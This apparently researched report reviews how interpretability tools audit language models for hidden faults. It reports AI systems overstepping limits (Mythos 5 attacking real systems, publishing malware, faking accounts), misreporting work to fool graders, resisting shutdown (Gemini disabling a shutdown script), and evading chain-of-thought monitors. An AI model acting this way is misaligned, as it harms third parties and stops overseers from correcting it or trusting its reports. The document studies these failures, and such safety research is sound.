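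They therefore ran a version of the game that could separate the two. The auditor was a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, and the target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same fault. The NLA and the SAE were both trained on general text that didn't include the made-up documents. Anthropic reports that with an NLA but no access to the training data, the auditor found the underlying motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools.

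In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA over the reply. The NLA's text described the chocolate as one of the "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing that connected the chocolate to its cause. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the game.

This is the best evidence so far that an internal method can find something that cheaper ones miss, but there are several reasons for caution:

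- The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time.
- The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant feature. NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the reward model, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
- When the auditor could search the text from the first stage of training, ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing. Given the data from the later stages too, the auditor did worse, because it mostly searched there.
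- The NLA helped to explain the quirks but not to find significantly more of them.

AuditBench covers many more faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to programming problems the model can't solve. Each behaviour has four versions, because the models learned it either from sample conversations or from documents describing it, and then received either milder or tougher training against confessing.

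An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was correct. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a helper model write varied text openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools, in which the target wrote the user's messages or continued a reply someone else had started, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

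None of the five internal tools (SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering) did as well as the text-continuation tool. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the text-continuation tool reached 86.6%. On models that had learned from conversations, the internal tools made almost no difference. After the tougher training against confessing, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Overall, steering towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

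Individual cases were more encouraging. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user brought up specific legislation. In one version, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. But it found it in 15 with each of two text-only tools.

The investigator agent was part of the problem. On the model that fakes programming solutions, the SAE showed features for the input format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. It also underused good tools that needed no internal access. Without the helper model, it never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent might get more from the same evidence, though it would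 presumably get more from the simple tools too.

### Are planted faults like real ones?

Nobody knows how well these results carry over to faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief retraining changes a small, readable part of a model. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may be more spread out and harder to find.

How researchers plant a fault also affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, models trained on documents about their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained only on demonstrations of it. The target in the NLA experiment had been trained on documents that named and explained its fault, so the training had already supplied a phrase for the NLA to produce. If the bank's assistant had picked up a bias against older customers from thousands of past lending decisions, there might be no document describing the bias.

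On the other hand, developers don't usually train a model to deny a fault they don't know about, so chatting might work better on real faults than it did here. But chatting can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which access to inputs and outputs wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

AuditBench's main practical lesson is probably that a tool needs testing on several kinds of target. Someone who tested the internal tools only on the document-trained models with the milder training would have concluded that the tools help, but on the hardest models no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

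### Reading what the model wrote down

The simplest alternative is to read the model's chain of thought, where the provider shows it. This sometimes reveals more than an internal method does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two in the blackmail scenario, looking for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. The written reasoning showed this suspicion more often than the NLA did. The researchers had run the NLA on only 50 tokens of each response, which could be thousands of tokens long, and those 50 usually didn't include the passage that stated the suspicion.

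The main weakness of a chain of thought is that it can leave out things that influenced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's made-up cosine calculation omitted the fact that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, and Opus 4.6's chain of thought omitted the reward for even numbers. It is much harder to tell how often this happens in ordinary use, because a researcher first has to know what influenced the answer.

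Tests of Opus 4.6 allow a rough comparison between using the NLA and reading what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the model's responses to 16 evaluations. On ten of them, the NLA's text suggested that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of responses. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected one. The team chose 5% because the NLA had also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

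These figures depend on the NLA correctly reading the model's suspicion, which nobody can observe directly. The researchers checked it by rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic, which should make the model less suspicious. The NLA readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations they tried, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. This supports using the readings to compare evaluations, but it doesn't show that a reading of 20% means the model is suspicious 20% of the time.

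Simpler methods might detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested just as well as the NLA does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, and training a probe to detect suspicion. They prefer the NLA to a follow-up question because asking prompts the model to reconsider the whole conversation, and because the model might not answer honestly. These are sensible reasons to expect the NLA to do better, but it would take a measurement to show that it does.

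Chains of thought may be getting less useful as a check. The GPT-6 Astra model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in *monitorability*, which is how well a reader can detect problems from the model's written reasoning. Astra did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

OpenAI notes that the evidence that Astra can evade its monitors comes largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model can therefore behave better on average even as its misbehaviour becomes harder to notice by reading its chain of thought.

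That strengthens the case for developing internal methods, because they have a weaker rival to beat. It doesn't make their output any more accurate.

### Which jobs favour internal methods?

If the bank knows what it wants to detect and can label enough examples, a probe is the strongest baseline, and SAEs have mostly failed to outperform it. Much routine monitoring fits this description, such as flagging customers who seem to be in financial distress. If the bank wants to change the assistant's behaviour, it should first change the assistant's instructions and then consider retraining.

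The best way to search for an unknown fault is less clear. On current evidence, the bank should first run a large and varied set of prompts, which it can do without the weights, and search the training data if it has any. Internal tools are worth adding when those methods stop producing leads, or when the bank has found several odd behaviours and wants to know whether they share a cause. The NLA did best at that second task, but NLA outputs often contain false claims, so the bank would still need to check what it finds.

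Looking inside a model can reveal more than simpler methods do when the question is how the model arrived at an answer. Resending the pensioner's message with different ages could show that age affects the assistant's decisions, and that might be all the bank needs for a discrimination complaint. It wouldn't show whether the assistant had misjudged her ability to repay or had judged it correctly and refused anyway, and those faults might need different repairs. In a real case, Haiku answered less accurately when people said they meant harm. Counting the wrong answers could have shown the drop in accuracy, but finding the cause required looking inside the model.

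## What have these methods shown about real models before and after release?

Before a real release, nobody knows whether the model has a fault to find, unlike in an auditing game, where the organisers planted one and can check the answer. Most detailed public accounts of using interpretability before release come from Anthropic, which did so in its audits of several Claude models in 2025 and 2026. Other evidence supports the explanations much better in some cases than in others.

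### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it suspected a test?

Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 4.5 its most aligned model when it came out in 2025. The model was also far better than earlier ones at recognising tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. It makes good test results hard to interpret, because the model might behave worse when it thinks it isn't being tested.

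Anthropic's system card for the model describes an experiment in which researchers identified directions in the activations related to tests or to fake and suspicious content, then suppressed them while the model went through staged scenarios. With some of these directions suppressed, the model misbehaved more often, though generally not more than earlier Claude models had. Anthropic released the model and took the result as a reason to make its tests more realistic.

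The result is good evidence that something in those directions was improving the test scores, but weaker evidence that the cause was a suspicion of being tested. Suppressing a model's sense that a situation is suspicious might make it behave worse in real use too. If the bank did this to its assistant, the assistant would probably be more likely to accept a forged payslip, but that wouldn't show that it had previously behaved well because it suspected a test.

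### GPT-4o and the "toxic persona"

In OpenAI's best-known case, from 2025, researchers deliberately retrained GPT-4o, then a production model, on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong health advice. The retrained models also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*.

To explain it, the researchers used an SAE to compare the model's features before and after the retraining. One feature that had become more active responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to the words of morally dubious characters. OpenAI called it a "toxic persona" feature and proposed that the bad examples had strengthened a type of character the model could already imitate, rather than teaching it a separate bad habit for each subject.

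Turning the feature up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down in the retrained models reduced their misbehaviour. Getting the expected effect in both directions, and in two versions of the model, supports the explanation. OpenAI also largely repaired the models by retraining them on a few hundred good examples, but this is weaker evidence for the explanation because good examples might help whatever the mechanism was.

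The case is a warning to companies that retrain a model on their own data, which might include a lot of bad advice. It doesn't show that GPT-4o had this fault when it was released. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's features, but they can at least study emergent misalignment in open-weight models, where other researchers have produced it.

There is less to report from Google. The Google DeepMind study of harmful requests used Gemma 2, an open-weight model, and compared ways of detecting a known problem. It was not an attempt to explain an unexpected fault in Gemini.

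### Why did Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian?

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over a conversation in which the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's text referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. These findings suggest that vodka, the obvious explanation, did not cause the Russian reply.

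They then counted references to languages in the NLA's text for five conversations, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. Each time, the text mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. A general tendency for the NLA to mention Russian would not explain this pattern, because it would be expected to appear in the Korean conversation too.

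The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to look for faint signs in English text that the user spoke Russian. The researchers later found examples of this kind in the training data.

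This is the most convincing of Anthropic's audit cases because a person could see what was wrong with the mismatched pairs by reading them, without having to interpret an activation. Finding the pairs doesn't quite prove that they caused the fault. To show that, someone would have to retrain the model without them and see whether the switching stopped. An engineer who saw Russian replies to English prompts might also have thought to search the training data for the same pattern without an NLA.

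Outsiders can verify very little of this. The fault appeared in training versions that customers didn't use, and the training data is private.

### A calculation that ignored the calculator

During the same audit, automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's result when it was surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

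The model's answer happened to be right, but the same behaviour would be a serious problem in a bank, where an assistant might look up a customer's balance and then report its own figure instead. The fix would depend on the cause. The model might have computed the answer early and relied on it, or it might have deliberately hidden what the tool returned.

The NLA's text indicated that the model had arrived at 491 before it called the tool. The text referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

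They built an attribution graph to check the first part of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to the tool's 492, but more strongly to the early result.

Two different methods therefore agree on where the number came from, which is much stronger evidence than repetition of the same claim in the NLA's text. The graph provides less evidence about why the model did not disclose this. The conclusion that it wasn't planning to deceive depends on where "deception" and related words appeared in descriptions that are often wrong in their details. A further test would be to suppress the early answer and see whether the model then reported 492. An outsider could rig a tool in the same way and see whether a released Claude model ignores it, but could not check the explanation.

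### The flag in Claude Mythos Preview's script

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, described in the model's system card, found a more worrying example. In a training exercise, the model had to complete a task without macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and wrote at the top of its script that it had not.

The NLA's text described the model as reasoning about a grader and treating the false line as a way to mislead it, though the model itself wrote nothing about a grader or misleading one. Anyone reading the script could see that the line was false, so the NLA added only the motive.

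That motive is plausible, since a grader does score the model's work in training, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the Russian case. The model could also have written the line first as a statement of intent and then failed to follow it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the wider idea that a model can take a grader into account without mentioning it, in the experiment where Opus 4.6 gave even numbers because its instructions rewarded them. Their intervention supports the idea, but for another model and a much simpler task. A researcher could test the explanation of this script by removing the grader from the NLA's description, steering the model with the difference, and checking whether the false line disappeared.

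### How often does a model suspect a test?

The NLA study of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 is the most systematic of these audits. For each response, the researchers picked 50 tokens at random and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model then judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with this judge 97% of the time.

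To check the readings, they made three changes that ought to raise or lower the model's suspicion. The rewritten prompts were one of these.

| What the researchers did | Result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compared 16 evaluations with real use | Readings above 5% on ten evaluations, against 4% for real coding sessions | Tests differ from real work in subject and style |
| Added or subtracted a direction for being under test | Readings rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations tried in both directions | The NLA may just describe the concept that the researchers added |
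| Rewrote prompts to make them more realistic | Readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations | The model may register only that a prompt looks artificial |

In the second experiment, the researchers found the direction by comparing the model's activations on a prompt that announced a test with its activations on a similar prompt that didn't. In the third, they rewrote an exam question about identifying a chemical as a message from someone who had just made the substance in a lab and wanted help with the results.

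A response counted as suspicious if even one of its 50 descriptions mentioned a test, so small errors add up. If *q* is the chance of a false alarm at one token, and the errors are independent, then:

*chance of wrongly flagging a response = 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰*

If the NLA raised a false alarm on one token in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of responses. At one in a hundred, it would flag 39%. Errors within a response probably cluster, which would lower these figures. The 4% rate for real use comes from only 2 of 50 coding sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 13%. If the NLA flags 8% of responses on a test, that may be no higher than its rate in ordinary work.

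The two flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations, so the model was presumably representing the subject of the conversation, not suspecting a test. This matters for the other readings, because a description that mentions a test doesn't necessarily mean the model believes it is being tested.

A related objection is that the model may represent only that a text looks artificial, not that it is a test. People also write artificial text for other reasons, such as role-play and grammar exercises. A better experiment would compare readings on a scene from a play, which is artificial but isn't a test, with readings on a test that doesn't look artificial because the tester copied a real customer's complaint word for word. If the readings were high for the play and low for the complaint, they would be tracking artificiality.

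If the bank only wants to know whether test results will carry over to real customers, either state is a problem, provided it changes the model's behaviour. A claim that the model is deliberately hiding its true character from examiners needs much more evidence, because a model can detect that a prompt looks odd without intending to hide anything.

The readings also sometimes missed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's text showed no sign of this, even for tokens right next to that passage.

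Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the rate was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy, and discovering unethical information. Those are the scenarios in which a developer most needs the model to behave naturally. The same doubts about what the state represents apply to the 29% figure, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

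### Claude models that broke into real systems

The reverse problem appeared in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had attacked real systems while writing that they were in a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four break-ins during tests, in two of which the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Each model's task was to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

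In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked its login details, which the model used to get into a security company's live database. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated.

In July Anthropic largely accepted that account and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it changed its mind and admitted that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

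The evidence that did most to change the picture came from experiments on behaviour:

- Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.
- They reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, with extra signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way.
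- When a line of output stated outright that the target was a live system on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.
- Asked whether its actions might do real harm, the model said yes 13% of the time in ordinary questions and 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

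Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. The company found no evidence that the model had a goal beyond the assigned task.

The interpretability tools tested a narrower question, whether the model had doubts that it didn't write down. One tool, the *template lens* (T-lens), measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a particular word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, activations resembled those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, against 8.2% in similar sentences that served as a comparison. The other tool was an NLA. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly referred to a simulation, the NLA's text indicated that the environment was real, although the model's own words nearby did not.

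Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive, which seems about right. The 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate for an exercise that really was simulated. When the model filled in a payment form, the NLA described a real checkout page, but it might well produce the same description for a convincing fake. The description could reflect what was on the page rather than whether the model believed the page was real.

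Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to follow-up questions. Among 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated, the NLA gave a stable signal of rationalisation in 103 (4%). One description referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing out an argument for continuing, so the phrase may only summarise the text.

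The analysis of a second incident had a better comparison, between answers in which the model continued and answers in which it stopped. An unreleased research model had lost its assigned target and broken into neighbouring systems belonging to other organisations. Anthropic asked it whether it would go on if it knew its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA gave a stable rationalisation signal in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

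That is the right sort of control, but it provides only weak evidence because just 15 of the 225 answers did not continue. At a rate of 10 in 210, one would expect less than one signal among 15 answers, so finding none would be unsurprising.

For Claude Opus 4.7, behavioural evidence was enough to explain the model's actions fairly clearly, without analysis of its activations. The model attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and it wrote openly that the company's website was real. Adding a record that showed a business several years old made no difference. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which the model interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer message from the user cut it to zero. The model seems to have acted on an unexamined assumption that it had permission.

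Anthropic has examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, in less depth.

### What the audits missed

Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. The audit had therefore found a relevant trait, but evidence that a model represents an action as forbidden doesn't show how severe its misconduct will be. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not warn it that the problem was this severe.

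Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents. In one simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic could not find a single cause in the training data. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain part of the improvement.

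Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as having no real stakes. This strengthens the case for monitors based on activations, which might be less easily misled by such reasoning, but the faint signals from the T-lens and the NLA give little reason to rely on one yet. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

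### The UK incident, investigated twice

A separate incident happened during tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

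Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real. At the end of the month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing the incident in depth, and the two organisations investigated independently.

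In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) studied what the model did and said. They ran simulated copies of the original evaluation and questioned the model about what was in scope. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less prominently.

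These findings are close to Anthropic's conclusions about the PyPI incident, which makes both more credible and suggests that they could have been reached without internal evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have been more aware of the evaluation. Behaviour in a simulation can't easily separate these explanations, because both predict good conduct. Researchers could test them by suppressing the signs of evaluation awareness inside a newer model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet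 4.5, and seeing whether the attacks came back. They would need a control direction of the same size, and they would still have to work out whether they had suppressed a belief about testing or a more general sense of caution.

### How much could outside reviewers see?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed more of Anthropic's safety work than most outsiders have. Its access has varied from one review to the next:

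- In October 2025, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received drafts of the company's report both with and without redactions.
- In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text and other material.
- In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to an independent METR investigation of the four break-ins. It was to last eight weeks at first, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who could share confidential information.
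- In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

The agreement on the break-ins helped uncover the fourth incident, which Anthropic had missed in its first search but found while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

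Access widened again on October 15, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. But reviewers can't always publish the evidence they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the speed of AI research rather than interpretability, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted material.

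Google, Meta and OpenAI have also opened up to some extent, joining Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them. But the outside inquiry into OpenAI's escaped agents lasted only six days, and investigators could not query the main model. Access can also shrink, as when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

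Reviewing a company's argument about risk is also not the same as repeating its interpretability experiments. Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident, so anyone can judge whether the model's written reasoning was biased. It has also published code for training NLAs and a version of the software it uses to stage its audits, which an outsider could use to build a similar scenario for an open-weight model and look for unwritten doubts there. But checking whether 44 of those 234 actions really carried a sign that the model knew better requires access to Mythos 5's activations.

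## Can a whole model be explained, or only particular cases?

The audits of Claude and GPT-4o explained things the models had already done, in tests or in use. That can be enough to repair a fault or answer a complaint. But a regulator might want the bank to promise that its assistant will never turn anyone down because of their age. That promise covers every future message, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

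Suppose the bank replaces the age state in 10,000 typical refusals and finds that age caused none of them. If these are a random sample of the refusals the assistant will make, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest rate of age-based refusals that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

*highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure*

The rate here is 3 in 10,000, so an assistant that turns down a million requests a year could still refuse about 300 people because of their age. More tests would lower this rate but never to zero, and it doesn't apply to kinds of message missing from the sample.

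To show that a model can't behave in a certain way, researchers would need an explanation that leaves out nothing that could produce that behaviour. A trace of one refusal can be useful even if error terms make up a fifth of it. But on another message, the unexplained part of the computation might connect the customer's age to the refusal.

### The plan to read a model like source code

The field originally aimed for something close to a complete account of a model. In a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues compared mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into "human-readable source code". They hoped this would explain known safety problems and perhaps help anticipate problems in models not yet built.

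In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set 2027 as the target for a version of this ambition. Anthropic's goal was that interpretability could by then "reliably detect most model problems".

Amodei's main reason was that watching a model's behaviour is a poor way to find deception, since a deceptive model would try to behave well when watched. He compared it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Similarly, developers learn of a jailbreak only when somebody finds it, but understanding the mechanism might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. He also mentioned mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

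He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He was willing to bet that interpretability would become a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The deadline therefore seems to reflect when he expected powerful AI more than when he expected the methods to be ready.

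Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic would have found about 3% of them, and probably less, because most of those features were dead.

The 2027 goal was also more modest than the 2021 aim. A scan that reliably found most problems would still miss some, so even a developer who fully met the goal wouldn't be justified in claiming that a model would never misbehave.

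With 2027 less than a month away, Anthropic's published results are well short of the goal. Its pre-release checks did not reveal how reckless Claude Mythos 5 could be. Without the training data, its auditing agent usually missed the motive behind a planted fault, even with an NLA. Amodei still thinks the work matters. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists developers' ability to look inside a model among the things that determine whether they lose control of it.

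### Why two laboratories changed course

By then the research teams at two leading laboratories had moved away from full reverse engineering. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the first change in December 2025. The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, its own included, and it lists several obstacles that still stood in the way:

- SAEs leave a significant error in their reconstructions, and the team saw no sign that this would go away.
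- When a researcher removes part of a model, other parts often compensate. The behaviour can then survive the removal of a part that normally causes it, which makes ablations hard to interpret.
- Current models write long chains of thought, call tools and work over many turns. Each token comes from a partly random choice and becomes input for the next step, so a full explanation would have to cover far more than one pass through the network.

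The team also regrets how it measured progress in 2024, when it designed SAEs with smaller reconstruction errors without knowing how small the error had to be for any practical purpose. It now asks researchers to choose a *proxy task*, a test that stands in for the real goal and has a measurable result, and to try the simplest methods first.

In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a set of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

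The change to the instructions makes this a convincing explanation of Gemini's behaviour on that task, and the team found it without needing access to the model's internals. But the explanation doesn't show that Gemini would accept being shut down in every other setting.

The Google DeepMind team's main example of useful work on model internals is Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team reports that the model's misbehaviour rate on existing tests had dropped to 0%, and that steering it away from evaluation awareness raised the rate to about 8%. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The team acknowledges that side effects of the steering are hard to rule out.

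A proxy task can also mislead researchers. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that lied strategically.

Google DeepMind keeps the older programme of ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and wants to judge it by whether it helps with real tasks. It still values SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for. It also leaves room for curiosity-driven research, but aims to see within two weeks whether a new direction is working.

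Anthropic announced its own change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully, by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. He writes that over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

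Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what safety work now needs. First, models may be doing more of their thinking without showing it in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Second, the attacks on real systems created demand for people who could investigate what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Third, alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so the team wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour in other situations.

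Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but at various levels of detail and no longer mainly by listing components. The change brings the team closer to Amodei's goal in one respect, because a monitor for unspoken misbehaviour could detect problems without a complete account of the model. But the team's main work is no longer the research that might eventually have produced such an account.

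Critics of the pragmatic approach argue that the most important scientific discoveries have often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defends the ambitious programme because he thinks deep understanding is more likely to carry over when models change. His argument is reasonable, since a steering direction that works on Sonnet 4.5 may not work on its successor, and a team that doesn't know why it worked will have trouble predicting whether it still will.

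### Proofs about a limited set of inputs

Some researchers want to combine interpretability with *formal verification*, in which a computer proves that a system has a property for every input in a defined set. They want guarantees narrower than a proof that a language model will never produce anything harmful. One example is a proof that a circuit can't activate a forbidden feature on a certain class of inputs. Another is a proof that an edit removes a fault on those inputs and leaves every other specified behaviour unchanged.

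Suppose researchers found that a small circuit in the bank's assistant computes the following, with money in thousands of pounds:

*refusal score = max(0, loan − income) + max(0, age − 75)*

The assistant refuses whenever the score is above zero. The bank wants to prove that it never refuses anyone aged 18 to 100 whose income is at least as large as the loan. A verifier can split the problem into cases:

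1. If the customer is 75 or younger, the age term is zero. The loan term is zero too, because the income covers the loan. The score is therefore zero for every such customer, and this part of the claim is proved.
2. If the customer is older than 75, the score is at least the age minus 75, which is above zero. The claim is false, and a 76-year-old who earns £50,000 and wants to borrow £20,000 is a counterexample.

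A million test messages from people under 75 would all have passed. The verifier finds the problem without checking each customer, because the formula is simple arithmetic within each case.

Proofs of this kind exist for small networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a solver called Reluplex to check networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. They proved, for example, that one network would advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges.

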